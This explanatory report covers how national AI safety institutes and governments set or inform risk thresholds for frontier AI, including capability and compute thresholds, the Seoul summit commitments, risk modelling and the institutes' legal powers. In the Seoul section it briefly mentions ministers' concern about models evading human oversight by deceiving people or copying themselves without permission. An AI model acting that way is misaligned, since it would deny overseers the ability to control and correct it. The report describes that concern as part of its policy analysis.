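# The role of national AI safety institutes in setting risk thresholds for frontier AI

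## Risk thresholds, and why governments turned to their testing institutes

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be, for example a ceiling on the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have used such limits for decades. Since 2024, governments have discussed similar limits for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. These models might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Several proposals would give part of the work of setting thresholds to national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first of these institutes in November 2023. Testing a model is different from deciding how much danger a country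 should accept, and the ministers who founded the British institute kept that decision out of its remit.

### Kinds of threshold

A tolerance level is the amount of risk that a society or decision-maker agrees to bear, and a risk threshold expresses that level in numbers. A common example, used in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

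Aviation regulators can hold manufacturers to a figure like that because they have records of past failures and a good understanding of how parts break. Developers of frontier AI have neither, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body. The models are new, they keep changing, and people use them for almost anything. But at a workshop that the OECD co-hosted, some participants pointed out that the nuclear industry was also young when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

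In the meantime, most practical work relies on substitutes for risk thresholds, such as capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers further safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can check for that ability directly, but nobody can directly measure a yearly probability of mass death. Risk also depends on more than ability. If two models are equally capable, one that anyone can download may be much more dangerous than one with strong safeguards. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone can miss such context.

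A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Nobody has to run the model to apply this test, but compute is the crudest of these measures, because better algorithms let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computation, and a very large model may be harmless. Generally, the closer a threshold is to actual harm, the harder it is to tell whether a model has crossed it.

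### Who sets them now

Developers set most risk thresholds for frontier AI. They write them into their safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the dangers a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Capability thresholds are the most common type.

The wording of the thresholds varies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared what the frameworks contained on cyberattacks. Seven developers had capability thresholds. Several of these were based on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with what they could do without it. Amazon's threshold refers to "material" uplift, Microsoft's to "meaningful" uplift and Google's to "sufficient" uplift, but none of the three puts a figure on it. Magic, a smaller developer, set numerical thresholds, including a tenfold fall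 in what it costs a malicious expert to discover new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. xAI had no cyber threshold yet and relied on training its models to refuse. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the danger without specifying a level.

Meta instead listed outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. Meta calls these risk thresholds, but the cyber outcomes that Jackson and colleagues reproduce have no probabilities attached, so they are not risk thresholds in the sense that the aviation figure is. A model that crosses one company's threshold may not cross another's, and in most cases the company that set the threshold also judges whether its model has crossed it.

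American policy has so far left this arrangement in place. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

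### The institutes and their changing names

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains why Britain wanted its own testing body. The companies that made the most advanced models did most of the evaluations themselves, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge about weapons and national security, so only a government could run them. The new institute would evaluate models, do safety research, and pass information between companies, officials and foreign partners.

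Ministers also made clear that the institute was not a regulator. It would not designate any AI system as "safe" or be responsible for decisions to release one. Part of the reason was technical. The UK government warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to show that its safeguards worked.

On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, under either name). According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that its work would not change.

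The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

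On 29 September 2026, the same day as the accord, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order directed all federal departments and agencies to use "super intelligence" instead, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By 12 October, presumably because of the order, Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Most writing about the centre uses the name CAISI, which remains more convenient.

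The latest change barely altered the center's tasks. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is close to Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates capabilities that may endanger national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Some of the people it answers to might well see an internationally agreed risk threshold as regulation of that kind.

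Other countries followed the British and American lead. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, groups Japan's institute with those two as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office is the notable exception, because the standards it sets feed into a wider regulatory process.

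In November 2024 representatives of ten institutes and offices met in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. The new names emphasise security, standards and measurement, which could still include work on thresholds but don't suggest that the members expect to decide what level of safety is enough.

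### What governments undertook at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, co-chaired by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 27 countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Their ministers acknowledged a role for governments in identifying the thresholds at which the risks of frontier models "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They planned to do this with companies, academics and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the next summit, in France. They were mainly concerned about models that give non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

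The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". This went further than the ministers' statement, which does not use the word "shared" in its passages on thresholds. The ministers adopted a plan to collaborate and an "ambition" to produce proposals.

Elsewhere in the AI Seoul Summit statement, the ministers planned to use the institutes to share good practice and evaluation datasets and to work on guidelines for safety testing. Nobody at Seoul gave the institutes the specific job of finding thresholds.

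A day earlier, 16 AI companies had agreed to a companion text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the AI Seoul Summit (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to explain how it had chosen those thresholds. In the extreme, if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to define these thresholds with input from trusted actors, "including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The text doesn't specify who judges when input is appropriate or what a company must do with the advice it gets, so a developer that had never consulted its government could argue that it had kept the commitment.

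Under the two texts, governments were to identify the point at which risk becomes severe, and companies the point at which it becomes intolerable. Calling a risk severe at least partly describes what might happen, while calling it intolerable is a judgment about whether to accept it. Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary at the time, described the same division in the UK government announcement, saying that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work on "thresholds where risks become severe". On that reading, developers were to set the tolerance level with governments among their advisers, although one might have expected governments to keep that decision for themselves.

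### What has come of it

At the French summit in Paris in February 2025, UK AISI and the OECD's AI unit held a workshop on thresholds with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, several developers and the EU AI Office. The discussion seems to have been useful, but the OECD's account of it contains no proposed level for any risk. It ends with open questions, including what to do if a model crosses a threshold.

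Almost a year later, in January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that there was still no "single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds" of the kind the ministers had wanted. They judged that the companies' thresholds were poorly grounded in specific accounts of how an attack would unfold, and that the governments' efforts were "vague or high-level".

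The most concrete step by a government since then bypassed the American institute. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure models' skill at cyberattacks, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, makes that determination. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role in the wider exercise. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This is a capability threshold set by a government official, so it goes further than anything agreed at Seoul, but it determines only which models qualify for early government access. The order expressly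 creates no licensing requirement, and it does not state how much risk is too much.

The institutes have meanwhile kept to measurement. In July 2026 their network completed its first guidance on best practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability during testing. According to NIST, CAISI has published a draft on how to evaluate uplift, with comments open until 22 February 2027. This work could eventually give words like "material" and "meaningful" a definite meaning, but it cannot settle how much uplift to accept.

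The institutes appeal to governments for this task largely because they already exist. Developers tend to set thresholds for the same few dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own), and the institutes test for many of them. A minister who wanted to set a threshold would need to know how close today's models come to it, and few other civilian offices could find out. Proposals differ on how much of the decision should follow from that expertise, and they give the institutes one or more of three roles. An institute that advises supplies evidence and options, and someone else decides. An institute that drafts writes the threshold itself, or the standard that contains it, for another body to adopt. An institute that certifies judges whether a particular model or developer meets the threshold.

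## Which parts of a threshold are measured and which are chosen

A threshold might, for example, limit the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people to 1 in 10,000 per model per year. This limit has at least eight parts. A testing body such as UK AISI can supply only some of what those parts require, and someone has to choose the rest.

| Part | In the example | What testers can measure | What someone must choose |
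|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Deaths in one event | Which dangerous tasks a model can do | Which harms and causes count |
| Size | 1,000 deaths | How deadly similar past events were | Where severe harm begins |
| Probability | 1 in 10,000 | An estimate of the actual risk | The highest risk to accept |
| Period | One year | How long the steps of an attack take | How far ahead to look |
| Unit | Each model | How many models are in use | Whether to limit each model, each developer or the world total |
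| Baseline | Not stated | How people perform without the model, or with older ones | Which comparison to use |
| Required confidence | Not stated | How widely the estimates vary | How sure to be before a model passes |
| Test result | Not stated | The score | The score that triggers action |

### Kind, size, period and probability

Much of this breakdown follows Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), whose *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* has the same title as the OECD's paper. They compared limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries. They argue that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios, because each scenario is only part of the total risk. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for debris, toxic release and blast, but later replaced them with one limit of 100 × 10⁻⁶ for all three together, which is about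 the same total. If the limit in the example covered only biological attacks, and an equal limit covered cyberattacks, a model could pass both with twice the total risk.

A limit also needs a rule for which harms count as caused by the model. At a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. That still includes some remote consequences, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects, which would include harm by malicious users but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

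There is no natural point at which harm becomes severe, so developers set their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of 12 developers. xAI set the point at "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", while OpenAI set it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the 12 paired a size of harm with a maximum acceptable probability, so none had a complete risk threshold.

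The period a limit covers matters because some harms take time to develop. Regulators set aviation limits per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year. For AI, a one-year period would suit a company's planning cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that a group might need several years to develop with a model's help.

Other industries offer little guidance on the probability itself because their limits vary so widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from one in a million down to one in 100 billion. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities treat one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. Swiss authorities set both limits 100,000 times lower for fixed installations and tunnels. The limit in the example is lax by these standards, although the units differ.

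Some of the variation reflects attitudes to large disasters. Dutch nuclear regulators require an accident that is ten times as deadly to be 100 times less likely. If they cared only about the expected number of deaths, ten times less likely would be enough. Their formula limits the probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths to one in a billion per year. No test of a reactor or an AI model could show whether they are right to be so averse to large accidents.

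Regulators can also try to derive a limit from costs and benefits. Maritime regulators did this by estimating how much benefit society requires for each expected death in aviation, using company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

### The unit

The example allows 0.1 expected deaths per model per year (1,000 × 1/10,000). If 20 models are in use for ten years (200 model-years), each exactly at the limit and with independent risks, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The expected number of deaths is 20.

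The 1 in 10,000 figure could instead apply to each developer or to the whole world. The table below assumes that five developers have four models each and divide their allowance equally. The last column gives the result for a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000.

| The limit applies to | Allowance per model | Chance of an event in ten years | Model at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | Passes |
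| Each developer | 1 in 40,000 | 0.5% | Fails |
| All models together | 1 in 200,000 | 0.1% | Fails |

A risk limit for each model is the easiest to apply, since testers can examine one model at a time, but the total risk grows as companies release more models. A developer could double its allowance by releasing two models. A worldwide limit would hold the total steady, but every new model would shrink the allowance of the others, and someone would have to divide the total between companies and countries. Testers can count the models and add up the risk they are allowed, but whether to accept more total risk in return for easier entry to the market is a value choice.

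The risks also may not be independent. If the 20 models shared a weakness, all 20 disasters would happen in the same year or not at all. With a limit per model, the chance of such a year in a decade would be only 0.1%, but 20,000 people would die that year. The expected number of deaths would still be 20. Anyone who thinks this case is worse than the first shares the Dutch regulators' aversion to large accidents.

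### The baseline

Many of these dangers existed before AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore generally prefer to limit marginal risk, the increase in risk that a model causes. They would express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

A threshold for increased risk needs a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use several, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes. Suppose the limit is an increase of 1 in 10,000 in yearly risk, and each new model adds 1 in 20,000 compared with its predecessor. Every model passes, but after ten generations the yearly risk has risen by 1 in 2,000, which is five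 times the limit. The paper calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Comparison with competitors can have a similar effect. Stelling and colleagues found clauses on marginal risk in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because its own addition to the risk "would be small". Koessler and colleagues worry about companies applying this reasoning to models they only expect from their rivals. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

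A fixed baseline, such as what people can do without any AI, would prevent this drift. But it would count abilities that people can already get from other models, and keeping one more such model off the market might not make anyone much safer. The baseline may also become hard to measure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect attackers to use AI so routinely that data on unaided attacks will become scarce. Testers might then have to recruit participants and have some work without AI.

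### The required confidence

Suppose the limit on a model's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and testers estimate the risk at 1 in 20,000, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, giving a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. The model passes if it is judged by the central estimate, which is half the limit, but fails if it is judged by the upper bound, which is five times the limit.

Even the central value is ambiguous. If the range is a 90% interval and the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), 1 in 20,000 is the median. High values pull the mean up to about 1 in 7,500, which is over the limit, and the mean is the right figure for calculating expected deaths. On the same assumptions, there is a 31% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit.

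Whether 31% is too high depends on how bad it would be to release a model that is too dangerous, compared with stopping a safe one and depriving people of its benefits. With a 31% chance of being over the limit, release has the lower expected harm only if a wrongful release is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (69 ÷ 31). Requiring 95% confidence that a model is under the limit means treating a wrongful release as 19 times as bad. No one can determine the correct ratio from the test data. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

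The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. In the example, a tenfold margin would have the same effect as judging the model by its upper bound.

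British nuclear regulators use two lines instead of a single cut-off. They treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In many industries with two lines, operators in the middle band must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A model with a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 would fall in that band, so its developer could release it but would have to keep looking for affordable safeguards. A wrong estimate matters less under this system, but someone has to choose a second line and judge what is disproportionate.

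### From a risk threshold to a test result

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to derive the test result that stands in for the risk. A regulator or company first defines a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold unless the developer adds safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which developers mainly rely on when deciding whether to train or release a model.

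A simple risk model for the example might multiply the number of serious attempts at an attack each year, the chance that the AI model's safeguards fail, and the amount by which the AI model's help raises each attempt's chance of success. Suppose there are two attempts a year and the safeguards fail one time in ten. The limit then allows the AI model to raise the chance of success by 1 in 2,000 per attempt (0.0001 ÷ 0.2). If the safeguards fail half the time, it allows only 1 in 10,000. So the capability threshold depends on the safeguards and on the number of attempts, which intelligence agencies probably know more about than model testers do.

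Testers can measure how often safeguards fail, at least against the methods they try. They cannot stage a real attack. Even with a harmless substitute, about 6,000 teams would have to try and fail before testers could rule out a success rate of 1 in 2,000 with 95% confidence. Instead, they test single steps, and experts estimate what the results imply for the whole attack. CAISI's draft guidance on uplift studies could make the tests more consistent, but experts would still have to make that estimate.

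Most developers have not tried to connect their capability thresholds to a probability of harm in this way. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework came close to a measurable standard for cyberattacks, suggesting that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. The company later removed the figure, for reasons that Jackson and colleagues could not establish in their study of cyber thresholds. Testers could check for a doubling fairly easily, but someone would still need a risk model to work out whether it takes the risk past 1 in 10,000.

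Koessler and colleagues argue that starting from risk would let regulators hold biological and cyber dangers to the same standard, because both would be expressed in the same units. A limit fixed in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But it would give the company a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack.

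They want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because risk estimates are still unreliable. A company might keep a capability threshold even though the estimated risk is too high, because the capability has large benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given the state of the science, but it gives companies back some of the freedom that fixing a limit in advance was supposed to remove, which weakens one of the main arguments for the method.

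### What risk models can deliver

The method depends on risk models that barely existed for AI in 2024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, covers two approaches that have appeared since. In the first, analysts divide an attack into steps and estimate how often attackers try it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how far an AI model's benchmark scores should change those estimates. Ziosi and colleagues mention nine models of cyberattacks built this way. In the second, analysts build a Bayesian network, a diagram that links factors such as attackers' skill and the strength of defences. The probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it, so new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others.

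Both approaches can produce numerical estimates, but these may understate the risk. Analysts can model only some of the ways harm might occur, and Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound. Showing that a model is below a threshold requires an upper bound. If the scenarios behind the estimate of 1 in 20,000 account for only a third of the actual risk, that risk is about 1 in 6,700, which is over the limit.

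Most current risk models also treat their parameters as independent. According to the workshop paper, this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. If an attack has four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, the chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000 if the steps are independent. It is 1 in 10, a thousand times higher, in the extreme case where anyone who manages one step manages them all. Analysts could model how the parameters are related, but ten parameters form 45 pairs, and there is little data on any of them.

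Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to give meaningful estimates. Some researchers have tried using language models instead, but these have much the same design as the systems being assessed, and their estimates may be biased in ways that are hard to detect.

No one can yet check AI risk models against events, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with flood records. Uplift studies can test individual assumptions, and comparing several risk models with different structures can show how far the estimate depends on the structure. These models may agree on which of two safeguards is better while disagreeing about the total risk. Some participants hoped for estimates that are right to within an order of magnitude. On this evidence, risk models seem useful for comparing safeguards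 and finding the weak points in an attack, but they are much less able to show that an AI model's risk is below 1 in 10,000.

### Whether testers can leave the values to others

American regulators faced a similar mixture of facts and choices when deciding how to regulate saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress arranged for a study of how to make the science behind such decisions more reliable and objective. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished risk assessment, the scientific estimate of a danger, from risk management, the policy decision about what to do. Under this division, testers in the example would estimate the risk at 1 in 20,000, and policymakers would set the limit of 1 in 10,000.

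The committee recommended no radical changes to the organisations that did the assessments. Frank Press, the council's chairman, wrote in his covering letter that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not solve. The same is presumably true of AI, since creating an institute does not in itself fill the gaps in the data, although the institute can then collect better data.

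Some data may never be complete. In *Science and trans-science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) used the term "trans-science" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the probability of a very unlikely reactor accident, which engineers could measure directly only by running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. The AI example has the same problem. Confirming from experience, with 95% confidence, that models meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without an event, or 1,500 years with 20 models.

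A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, drew a further distinction between questions that science can never answer and those it cannot answer yet. Science cannot yet settle how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but larger and better studies would narrow the uncertainty. It can probably never determine the yearly probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, especially when the models change long before anyone could collect enough experience with them.

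The 1983 distinction holds so far, since a question of fact remains one even if it can't be answered. But the philosopher Richard Rudner had already made a stronger argument against it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk, and choosing between the median and the upper bound involves it.

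Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Her main case was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver because some slides were ambiguous. Counting every doubtful growth as a tumour could overstate the danger, and counting none could understate it. Scientists make this choice before anyone calculates a probability.

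AI testers must judge borderline cases. A participant in an uplift study might write a laboratory protocol that is nearly right but contains an error an expert would notice, and someone must decide whether to count it as a success. Testers must also decide how long to keep trying to draw out a dangerous ability before concluding that the model lacks it.

One common reply is that policymakers can set the values in advance and testers can apply them. Another is that testers can disclose probabilities and let others decide. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities instead. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so scientists must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

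In the example, both replies work well for the most visible choices. A minister could specify that the limit applies to each model, that the baseline is the world without AI, and that a model passes only if its upper bound is below the limit. Testers would then choose none of the settings that changed the result earlier. Without such instructions, the testers could publish the whole range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000, show the result for each unit and baseline, and avoid the words "pass" and "fail".

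The replies are less convincing when applied to choices made within the tests. Suppose the developer adds safeguards and the testers' new estimate is 1 in 150,000, again uncertain by a factor of ten. The upper bound is 1 in 15,000, so the model passes under the minister's rule. But the testers counted the nearly correct protocols as failures. Suppose counting them as successes would have doubled the estimate. The upper bound would then have been 1 in 7,500, and the model would have failed. The minister could add a rule about nearly correct protocols, but no one can write rules for every ambiguous result before seeing what the tests produce.

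Disclosure works better, because the testers could publish both calculations. But they can disclose only the choices they notice they are making, and every additional calculation makes the findings harder for a minister to use. Some value judgments will therefore stay with the testers even if someone else sets the limit. They can at least write down how they will score borderline results before they know which score would let the model pass.

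## The legal powers and resources of the institutes

A threshold binds a developer only if someone has the legal power to examine a model and act on the result. UK AISI and CAISI have neither power. They test the models that developers agree to show them, and developers may release a model regardless of the findings. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, enforces a statute. South Korea's AI Basic Act names the country's institute, but a minister holds the power to give developers orders.

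The table compares seven institutes. Each year in brackets is that of the law, announcement or report behind the entry.

| Institute | Legal basis | Parent body | Access to models | Can it give developers orders? | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None; policy paper (2023) | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) | Voluntary (2023) | No | Roughly $80–90 million; over three times CAISI's staff (2026) |
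| CAISI | None; executive decision (2023, revised 2025) | NIST, in the Commerce Department (2026) | Voluntary (2026) | No | $10–15 million (2026) |
| EU AI Office | AI Act (2024) | European Commission (2024) | Compulsory if requested (2026) | Yes, for the Commission | More than 125 staff (2025) |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (2026) | State electronics laboratory, under the science ministry (2024) | Voluntary (2024) | No; the minister can | — |
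| Japan | None; government decision (2024) | Information-technology Promotion Agency (2024) | Voluntary (2024) | No | — |
| Canada | None; government decision (2024) | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2024) | Voluntary (2024) | No | C$50 million over five years (2024) |
| Singapore | None; government designation (2024) | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University (2024) | Voluntary (2024) | No | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) |

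### Testing by agreement

NIST (2026) said in a briefing on 27 March 2026 that CAISI's agreements with developers let its testers use models before and after release. The developers waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break a model's safeguards, and CAISI shares the results with the developers in confidence. CAISI also chairs a task force that includes the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security. These agencies have experts in weapons and disease whom a small technical office would struggle to hire.

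In 2023 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily committed to let UK AISI test their latest models before release. About six months later, three of the four had not done so, according to *Safety first?* (2024), a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. When testers did get access, they could usually prompt a model and read its answers, but could not inspect the training data.

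Access seems to have improved since then. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister described UK AISI as "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute also recommends safeguards to developers, according to a written answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers evidently find some of this work useful. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

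An institute can therefore influence developers without having any power over them. But a company has its own reasons to fix a flaw that someone has found for free. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would cost the company far more, and it is much less clear that it would accept this voluntarily. A voluntary system also works poorly for developers who don't take part, and they may be the ones who most need a threshold.

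The US government showed in 2026 that it could stop a release when the Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable through export controls. That power does not belong to CAISI, the institute within the department. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. No one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

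### The statutes in Europe and South Korea

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises them. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

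None of this depends on a numerical risk threshold. But officials who ordered a recall would be judging the remaining risk too high, and so applying a tolerance level, even if it was unwritten. Of the seven bodies, only the AI Office can impose that judgement on a developer that objects.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It allows the science minister to run a safety institute, whose tasks include analysing risks and studying methods of evaluation. Developers of models above a compute threshold, which the government sets by decree, must assess and reduce the risks. If they do not, the minister can investigate and order them to correct the problem. Being named in a statute does not in itself give an institute power over developers, but it gives the South Korean institute a recognised role, which CAISI lacks, in a system where the minister can act on its findings.

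The institutes in Japan, Canada and Singapore are more like the British and American ones. Singapore's is part of a university, so it is the least likely of the seven to acquire powers over companies.

### Britain's promised bill

The UK institute has no statutory basis, although ministers have proposed giving it one. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said that a bill planned for the following year would make developers' voluntary agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public body with some independence from ministers.

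The bill did not arrive on that schedule. In August 2025 the government was still preparing to consult on it, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). On 20 May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in the House of Commons that UK AISI's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok model from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal and that the government had "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

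Computer Weekly reports that Ruth Anderson, a minister in Andy Burnham's government, has since told the Lords that UK AISI would move from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move could bring the institute's findings to the prime minister's attention more quickly, but it does not give the institute power over developers or make it an arm's-length body.

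### Money and staff

Published figures for CAISI's 2026 budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the law, which sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research but only a maximum for CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, reaches a total of about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. It counts only half because the loan covered two fiscal years.

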